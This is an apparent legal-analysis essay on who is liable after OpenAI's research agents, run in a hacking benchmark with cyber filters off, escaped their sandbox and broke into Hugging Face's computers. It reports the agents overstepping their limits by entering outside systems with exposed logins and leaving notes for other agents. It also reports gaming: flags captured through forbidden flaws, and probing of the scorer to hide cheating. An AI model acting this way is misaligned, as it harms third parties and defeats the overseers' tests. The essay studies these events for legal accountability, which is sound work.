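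It is hard to decide what a defendant must know, and when. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert only after the intrusion had ended, so probably no one at the company knew about the break-in while it was happening. Staff had more general knowledge beforehand. By late June, some had seen agents using an internal service as a route into the network. A judge might find that sufficient, reasoning that agents looking for ways out will probably end up in someone else's computer. A stricter judge would require proof that a particular person knew the agents were entering outside systems.

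Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The group alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation, and courts usually treat it as knowledge.

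The allegation about the agents' knowledge does not fit the instrument classification, because an instrument has no knowledge. It would help LASST only if a court attributed the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, and that would mean treating the agents more like staff. The allegation about employees has a stronger legal basis but may be hard to prove. In June, on-call staff saw no need to stop a suspicious run. If they suspected that agents were entering outsiders' computers and chose not to check, that could be wilful blindness. If they misjudged what they saw, it was at most negligence.

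LASST also relies on decisions that OpenAI made knowingly, including disabling the cyber filters and setting tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were running without proper safeguards. Such knowledge does not quite satisfy section 502, because a company can know that its safeguards are off without knowing that a break-in will follow.

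LASST faces another obstacle because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. Hugging Face could sue under section 502, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action for now. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* describes the claimed loss as resources that LASST had to divert to educating regulators and the public. This looks like a weak claim of loss, although in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that a doctors' association could sue an insurer on a similar basis.

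LASST wants a court order rather than damages. Part of the order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" causing unauthorised access, which would change little if OpenAI is right that it never did so knowingly. LASST also wants changes to how OpenAI develops its models, which would matter more. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general later brought a separate case.

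### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, OpenAI cannot defend itself against a civil claim by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Lotz notes that AB 316, a state law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, bars this defense. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a dentist's appointment book and she sues the company that ran the agent. Under AB 316, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. But the dentist still has to prove her claim, and the company can argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the deletion, because the statute expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability.

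AB 316 therefore bars a company from using its AI's autonomy as a defence, but leaves mostly intact the argument that the company did not know what the AI was doing. If nobody at OpenAI knew that agents were entering other people's computers, a claim under section 502 fails without OpenAI needing a defence, because knowledge is an element of the claim.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The Ninth Circuit's decision of 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity* was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) rightly treats the decision as important, but the decision settles little about agents that escape.

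Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and sued when the assistant accessed the store anyway. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on, but the appeals court set that order aside.

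Smith reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and so could not access anything in its own right. The customer using the browser was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity had only helped, and its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The claim under section 502 failed for the same reason.

The Hugging Face case involved no customer. OpenAI set the task, launched the agents and ran them in its own test environment, so a court looking for the person behind the tool would find only OpenAI. The Comet ruling does not help settle the question of intent, because nobody doubted that shoppers using Comet meant to visit Amazon. The judges also left open whether a company that exercised more control over its agent could itself be accessing a computer, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law.

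OpenAI could still rely on the decision's use of the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges applied the rule even though Amazon's claim was civil, and it would make it harder to read "intentionally accesses" as covering an entry that nobody wanted. But the judges also said the CFAA's purpose was to prevent hacking, and what the agents did to Hugging Face was plainly hacking.

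Perplexity argued that its assistant was just software with no intent apart from the user's, while Amazon stressed how autonomously it worked. After an escape, the company behind the system has reason to stress its autonomy, while the company's opponent has reason to call it just software.

### The negligence claim

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

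People generally owe a duty of care to those whom their activities might foreseeably injure, including strangers. But Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial, and American courts often refuse to compensate financial loss that does not come with damage to a person or property. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove nearby residents from their homes. Hugging Face has a stronger claim than those businesses because the agents got into its own machines and it had to rebuild some of them, but a judge might not accept that as property damage.

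To show a breach, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable company would be. It could point out that OpenAI resumed its cyber tests within days of a security incident that the agents had caused. OpenAI could answer that it designed the environment to be isolated, and that testing for dangerous abilities, which is itself a precaution, requires the filters to be off.

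No one can yet say with much confidence what reasonable care requires here. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Straits Times that "it's all a bit unwritten" because nothing similar had happened before. To judge whether a company took reasonable care, courts often look at what others in the same business do. OpenAI could point to the incidents at Anthropic and AISI as evidence that it was no worse than its peers, but courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless.

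Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. These records would help a company that had made a careful, sensible decision, but they would also help a claimant show exactly which risks the company knew about.

On causation, Hugging Face would argue that the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests in June. OpenAI might reply that a more modest precaution would have failed, since the agents regained internet access within days of OpenAI rebuilding the service they had been using. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability when another person's deliberate act leads directly to the harm, as when a burglar uses a ladder that a window cleaner left out. Classifying the agents as only OpenAI's instrument helps Hugging Face here, because it means there was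 no other person whose act could relieve OpenAI of liability.

The last step would defeat some claims entirely, including any by the targets in the British incident, who suffered no known harm.

Foreseeability matters for nearly every part of the claim, and it has become easier to prove since July 2026. A court asks what a reasonable company would have expected at the time, and the claimant does not have to show that the details were predictable. Hugging Face would only have to show that such a company could foresee agents told to hack one thing hacking something else. Calo expects that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent but that later defendants could not. Proving that a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said.

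Mishcon de Reya reached a similar conclusion two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Anthropic made its own disclosure a week later, so a laboratory that ran the same kind of test in August could hardly claim that the danger was unknown.

That publicity does not help a claim over the original break-in, because a court would judge OpenAI by what it knew or should have known before 11 July. Earlier incidents may matter more. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, which had to pause new sign-ups. OpenAI has said it is investigating. If the link is real, a claimant would want to know when anyone at OpenAI first noticed it.

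### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove. It has separate standards for operators and developers.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. The operator would not need to have wanted the agent to enter anyone's computer. This description leaves it unclear whether the operator or the agent has to be reckless, and an agent treated as an instrument cannot be reckless. Hawley's own explanation makes more sense because it applies the term to users, whom he describes in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* as liable when "they deploy the agents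 in a reckless way".

A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. This is close to negligence, except that the developer could face criminal as well as civil liability. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing what its models could do, because it was testing their hacking ability. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

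The separate standards would help when one organisation trains a model and another runs it. If the Act had applied to the British incident, a court would have examined how AISI deployed the agents and what safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI had built. The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general ask a court to stop an operator or developer from committing or attempting a hacking offence.

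The bill has not become law, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to. Hawley used the word "announced" in his press release, which Targeted News Service carried.

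Its prospects look poor. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House. Many Republicans worry about falling behind China. A hearing on 30 September ended without agreement. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) described a choice between Hawley's liability rules and the voluntary commitments that the White House and the industry prefer.

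A commentary on the conservative website RedState argued that heavy penalties would slow American AI development, and compared the bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal uses an AI agent to hack someone. It fails for the Hugging Face break-in, because no criminal was using the AI and only the company that made it was operating it.

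The developer standard is a more serious problem because "reason to know" could cover people who did not realise the danger but should have. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". Criminal law usually reserves prison for people who knew what they were doing or saw the risk, and it is hard to see why AI executives should be an exception when a large fine on the company would give it much the same incentive.

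Others would go further on compensating victims. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already lets victims sue, but only over a violation, so they have to prove intentional access. Ohm also proposed strict liability for deaths and serious injuries. On 7 October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

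### Contracts that make the customer responsible

While these lawmakers try to make developers pay, at least one large AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright.

A contract of this kind binds only the companies that agree to it. Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to compare room prices, and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system. The hotel didn't sign the contract, so it can still sue both the developer and the travel agency. But the contract might prevent the travel agency from recovering its losses from the developer. If the agency also promised to reimburse the developer, it might have to pay for the developer's losses as well as its own.

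The instrument classification makes the travel agency's position worse because the agency was using the instrument. Its best answer to a negligence claim is that it could not have foreseen a break-in by a price-comparison tool. The developer probably knew much more. OpenAI's own measurements showed that the instructions and software around a model can greatly change how often it attacks infrastructure, and a customer may have little idea of this. A rule based only on who was using the agent can therefore place liability on the company least able to prevent the harm.

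Courts can already refuse to enforce an unconscionable, or grossly unfair, contract term, but they rarely do so for a business that could have read the terms and gone elsewhere. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a separate bill, has provisions on developer and deployer liability and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

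## The system as a defective product

A claimant who sues over a defective product, such as a toaster that catches fire in ordinary use, does not have to prove what anyone at the company intended or knew. The court examines the product. The California Supreme Court set the modern American rule in 1963, in a case about a home woodworking machine that ejected a piece of wood, which hit its owner in the head. The maker was liable, however careful it had been, because it had put a defective machine on the market and the defect had injured someone.

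A product liability claim would avoid the main difficulty in the hacking claims against OpenAI, which is finding someone who knew that agents were entering other people's computers. Hugging Face would instead have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused its loss. The autonomy defence would be of little use to OpenAI, because a product that does dangerous things its maker never wanted is roughly what people mean by a defective product.

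### Which kind of defect an escape is

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as one cracked bottle in a sound batch. A design defect affects every copy because the design is unsafe, as with a heater so top-heavy that it tips over when a child brushes past. A failure to warn means the product lacks instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe, such as a label telling people not to mix a drain cleaner with bleach.

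A court would probably treat OpenAI's training as part of the model's design, because the problem wasn't a fault in one particular copy. Hundreds of agents joined the attack, and the training had sometimes rewarded the behavior behind it. A claimant might still argue that the model has a manufacturing defect, since OpenAI meant to build one that stays within limits and ended up with one that doesn't. That classification would help the claimant because a product with a manufacturing defect is defective regardless of what a better one would have cost. Anthropic's case is closer to a manufacturing defect, because its test environment was supposed to have no internet access but had it. However, that fault was in the environment, not the model.

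Warnings help only people who receive them and can act on them. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's research model, so no warning supplied with the model could have reached it. A warning matters more when one organisation trains a model and another runs it. If a developer that knew its model tends to attack infrastructure when a task is too hard supplied it to a travel agency without saying so, the agency could not take sensible precautions.

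Design defect fits the Hugging Face break-in best, but it is less obvious what was badly designed. OpenAI could defend the model by pointing out that it attacked infrastructure far less often when run with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software. It could defend the test environment by arguing that the same sandbox would have held a weaker model. A court that accepted both arguments would find no defect, which can't be right. A carmaker may sensibly test experimental brakes on a closed track, but not if the fence has a gap beside a main road. The court should likewise judge the model and the test environment together, because OpenAI ran a persistent model with its cyber filters off in a sandbox that had a way out.

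### Weighing an alternative design

Many American courts use a risk-utility test to decide whether a design is defective. They compare the product with a safer, practical alternative and ask whether the alternative would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost and any loss of usefulness.

OpenAI could have put a read-only copy of the necessary software into each sandbox before the test, instead of leaving the test environment a connection for installing software. An agent could still have installed tools from its copy, but could not have used it to leave notes for other agents or reach another machine.

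The main drawback is that engineers would have to predict which software the agents need. An agent that lacked a tool might fail a task it could otherwise have solved, and OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. But each ExploitGym task concerned one named flaw in a given program, so the software needed should be fairly predictable. Staff could also add a missing tool and run the task again.

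The alternative is worth adopting if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the loss from a break-in multiplied by the reduction in its probability. In a hypothetical case where the local copies cost $300,000 and cut the chance of a break-in from 4% to 1%, they are worth having if a break-in would cost more than $10 million. Hugging Face may have lost much less than that. But the court would consider the harm that was foreseeable before the test, and hundreds of agents with administrator-level control of a company's machines could have done far more damage than these did.

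OpenAI's best reply is that some connection always remains, because the model runs on other machines and has to send commands into the sandbox. Agents this capable might have found a flaw in that connection. That is possible, but a claimant only has to show that the alternative would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI would have a better answer to the suggestion that it should have used ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software, since those would have hidden the ability it was trying to measure.

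In California, once a claimant proves that a product's design caused an injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could significantly help a claimant against OpenAI, which holds most of the evidence. The calculation is otherwise much like the one in a negligence case, but OpenAI could not excuse a dangerous setup by showing that its staff had reasonably misread an alert.

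### An unreleased model and a bystander's bill

The risk-utility test helps Hugging Face only if product liability applies, and the biggest obstacle is that OpenAI had not released the research model. Strict product liability covers businesses that sell or distribute products. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the copies that joined the attack were running in OpenAI's own test. If a carmaker's engineer crashes a prototype into a parked van, the van's owner sues over the driving or the decision to test on a public road, because the carmaker has not supplied the prototype to anyone.

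A judge could extend the rule on defective products to models that a company is still testing. Courts have applied it to rented goods and free samples, and a company that tests models in order to sell better ones can spread the cost of accidents through its prices. But rented goods and samples have left the company's possession. If the rule also covered things that a company keeps for itself, it would become a rule about dangerous activities rather than products.

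Hugging Face's status as a bystander matters much less. In 1969 the California Supreme Court allowed people in one car to recover from the maker of another car whose defect had caused the crash. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a different one. There were other bystanders too. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services on the way.

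The type of loss is a more serious problem, as it is in negligence. Product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and a judge might decide that Hugging Face's machines had become untrustworthy without being damaged. That would be an odd result, because a company whose $2,000 server burned out would have a better claim than one that spent a million dollars checking whether its servers were safe.

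Even when a customer is using the agent, a claim can fail because of the type of loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The person who lost the place had a fair complaint, but no injury or damaged property.

### American rulings on AI software

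Companies have long argued that product liability is for tangible goods. Character Technologies made this argument after the mother of a 14-year-old user of its chatbot app who had killed himself sued the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let the mother's claim proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway considered the app a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in it rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

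This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that such interim wins may offer "false hope". More cases are on the way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers a group of lawsuits in San Francisco, at least five of them over deaths. Florida's attorney general included a strict liability claim when he sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). But OpenAI told a federal court in October that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

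Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas would help someone whose computer an agent had hacked. In chatbot and social media cases, claimants have to separate harm caused by design from harm caused by content, which the First Amendment often protects. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 order in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed a child regardless of the content. Appeal courts have yet to settle the issue. The hacking victim hardly has this problem, because taking over a computer is not an expression of ideas.

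But all these cases concern services that the public was using, and the AI cases are mostly about death or psychological harm, so they do not help Hugging Face with a claim over an unreleased model or a financial loss. Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, was more optimistic about proving fault. She said that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. A court could reason similarly about an agent discovered inside a stranger's server.

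### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled that software is a product. The revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, Directive 2024/2853) covers software whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. EU law does not define an AI agent, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent meets every part of the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

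The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write the rules into national law by that date. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany was well ahead of Spain in doing so in October. Ireland had not even published a draft law by 4 December, according to the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

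A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people have a right to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". That leaves very little room for the autonomy defence. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to prove that about an agent's tendency to get around its limits.

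The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Suppose a woman buys an AI agent to organise her files, and it breaks into her neighbour's home computer in search of storage space and wipes his family photographs. The neighbour has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if:

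- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and he doesn't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

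Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for professional purposes, and it does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy on their own. An individual whose private dataset the agents had read would get nothing either, since the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data but not leaked data. The same limits apply to customers. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses that an AI agent causes, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover lost money.

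The directive may not cover in-house testing. A company that builds a product for its own use can be a manufacturer, but it is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A laboratory that tested an unreleased model in a Swedish data centre might therefore come within the directive, though it would argue that a test is not a use. A test run entirely in the United States would fall outside the directive.

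Britain may follow the EU on software. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), its final report is due in late 2027.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to a hacked company. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). It would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Claimants would have had better access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did.

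Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was careless. A presumption about causation would probably have helped it little, because investigators have documented the break-in unusually well. The withdrawal matters more to a company that has only an incomplete record and no investigators from METR to complete it.

Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the idea. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development, the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly imposes control obligations, and its fines do not go to victims. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that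 neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when big AI companies run experiments that can cause harm.

Italy has legislated ahead of the EU. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

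### The AI LEAD Act

In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They would also be strictly liable for harm from a system that was unreasonably dangerous because of a defect.

The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee deals with several of the obstacles in the Hugging Face case. It defines "design" to include training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear, so a tendency to escape would count as part of the design. It defines "harm" to include financial injury. The act would also apply to harm from before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards.

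Under Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer, meaning whoever uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, it could mostly be held liable only in the developer's place, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and it could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the claims against a deployer that has done nothing wrong.

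These rules would protect a travel agency whose price-comparison agent hacked a hotel. The agency could normally leave the case once the developer was a party, and the developer could not enforce a contract term that unreasonably limited its liability. In the British incident, AISI would not be liable as a developer for switching off the cyber filters if Anthropic and OpenAI had authorised the change, because a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it.

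The bill would still be an awkward fit for the July break-in. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, but its main tests for a defect apply to the system "at the time of sale or distribution", and the research model was never sold or distributed. The bill also lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue, not companies, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Hugging Face might therefore have a loss that the bill recognises but no right to sue over it.

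### "At the end of the day, they're a product"

Hawley said at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that an AI agent's independence should not relieve its maker of responsibility. He was right, and product liability is a good way to apply that principle when a company sells an agent that injures someone.

But Hawley immediately added that makers should be responsible if they "make that product in a reckless kind of way", according to Roll Call. Claimants in an ordinary product case do not have to prove recklessness, and avoiding that kind of proof is the main advantage of calling agents products. Krishnan reported that Hawley also stated a simpler rule at the same hearing, that whoever makes a faulty product pays for the harm. The two rules would produce different results whenever a careful company built a dangerous agent. Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act relies on hacking law and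 reasonable safeguards instead of product defects.

Hawley gave two examples of harm. In one, agents crash a hospital's emergency room. Patients could be injured, so product liability would suit their claims well. In the other, agents shut down a bank and people can't get their money. Most of them would suffer only financial loss, which American product law usually doesn't compensate and the EU directive excludes.

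The Hugging Face break-in is even further from an ordinary product case, because no customer had the research model. OpenAI was running it and could have stopped it at any time. Hawley presented the break-in as the kind of failure that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries, but a recall gets a dangerous product back from customers, and OpenAI already had the model.

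## The system as a subordinate: agency and employment law

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage, even if it had chosen, trained and instructed her with care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this comparison in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, published shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. American law has no rule that makes a company liable for its AI agent in the same way. Such a rule would help Hugging Face a great deal, because it would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in or carelessly allowed it.

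### How an employer becomes liable

American lawyers call the rule that makes employers liable for their workers' wrongs *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A claimant has to show that the employer had the right to control how the worker did the job, and that the worker committed a wrong while acting within the scope of that job.

Suppose a removal man carelessly drops a piano on a parked car. His firm must pay for the car because his carelessness was a wrong, he is the firm's employee, and he was doing his job. He counts as an employee because the firm decides how he straps the load and which van he drives. The piano's owner normally owes nothing, because she hired the firm to produce a result and had no control over its methods. If the man had dropped the piano because a passing cyclist knocked him over, he would have done nothing wrong and the firm would owe nothing.

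### No duty, no wrong

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only when the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach at present, so it cannot commit a tort, and a claim that treats it as an employee fails. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* also rules out the employment relationship, because it requires a legal agent to be a person. A program remains its user's instrument even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

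An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even when the victim cannot sue the employee. In 1928 New York's highest court allowed a woman to recover from her husband's employer after his careless driving injured her, although the law then barred her from suing her husband. He had still breached a duty to drive carefully. An AI agent cannot be sued either, but unlike the husband, it also owes no duty that it could breach.

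A legislature could supply the missing wrong by giving AI systems real duties, but they might then have to be legal persons. It could also tell courts to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that take this approach. Under these bills, the developer would be liable for such conduct, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent.

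The Institute for Law & AI warns that matching AI actions to human ones may hide important differences. The comparison is easy for the Hugging Face break-in, since a person who used stolen credentials to enter the same servers would plainly have committed a wrong. It is harder for conduct that is harmful mainly because of its scale, such as the more than 16,500 reported scans of the United Nations' website that Dickinson Wright mentions, which have no obvious human equivalent.

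Dickinson Wright also points out that classifying AI as an instrument deprives companies of one defense. A company cannot claim that its software went off on a "frolic of its own", the traditional phrase for an employee who abandons the job for his own purposes. Applying employment law to AI agents would spare victims from having to prove that anyone at the company was at fault, but it would also let the company use the frolic defense.

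### Which company would be the employer

OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, gave them their tasks and ran them on its machines, so it would clearly be their employer. In the British incident, AISI ran models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained. Meta's case also involved an evaluation firm, Irregular. According to Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026), Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access.

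Courts have long had to decide who is liable for harm caused by borrowed workers. In a 1946 British case, a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores. The firm told the driver what to lift, and the contract described him as the firm's employee. When he injured a man, the court held the harbour authority liable because it still controlled how he worked the crane.

On that reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI would be the employers in the British incident, because their training shaped how the models went about the tasks AISI chose. But AISI also chose to give the models internet access, so a court might reasonably divide the liability. Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

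An ordinary customer has much less control. Someone who asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent, much as the piano's owner does with the removal firm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) therefore compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor, and would usually place liability for a harmful method on the developer or deployer. This is sensible for booking flights but would be less so for an organisation that orders a hacking exercise. The law already makes an exception for especially dangerous work, such as blasting, where the person who hires the contractor can be liable for the harm.

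### Cheating for the employer or for oneself

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked in a post quoted by AFP whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" ends the question of liability. For an employee's acts it does not, because an employer can be liable even for something it expressly forbade. In 1862 an English court considered the case of a London bus driver who had pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and damaged it. His employer had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he had been trying to win passengers for the company.

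Employers are generally not liable for what an employee does for purely personal ends. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online in 2014 because he resented a disciplinary warning. Although his job had given him access to the data, the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he had been pursuing a vendetta against the company.

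Weil gives the example of a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if he breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer. They pursued the top score, as OpenAI had told them to, but used means that its written rules for its models prohibited. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Dickinson Wright, was that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This supports Weil's comparison, because it describes the strategies as wrong but the tasks as the ones OpenAI had set.

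Weil wrote before METR's investigators found that the agents' actions were mostly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, so that their cheating would go unnoticed. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, and a faked score would have defeated that purpose. If a trainee accountant breaks into an examiner's office to cheat on her firm's qualifying test, the firm can argue that she was serving only herself. OpenAI can make the same argument about its agents, and an employer might even have been able to make it about the human employee in Weil's comparison.

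A court that accepted the employment analogy would probably still hold OpenAI liable. Many American courts require only that the employee acted partly to serve the employer, and the agents had begun with a task from OpenAI and kept returning to it. California courts apply a broader test, asking whether the employee's conduct was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to treat the loss as a cost of the employer's business.

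On that test, the research paper that introduced ExploitGym in May is awkward for OpenAI, whose researchers helped write it. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, notes that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 flags in the paper's tests, but only 120 counted because it had obtained the other 90 through flaws it was not supposed to use. Attacking a different company is a much bigger departure than using a different flaw in the same program, but it is hard to call the attack startling after those results.

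### Goals that come from training

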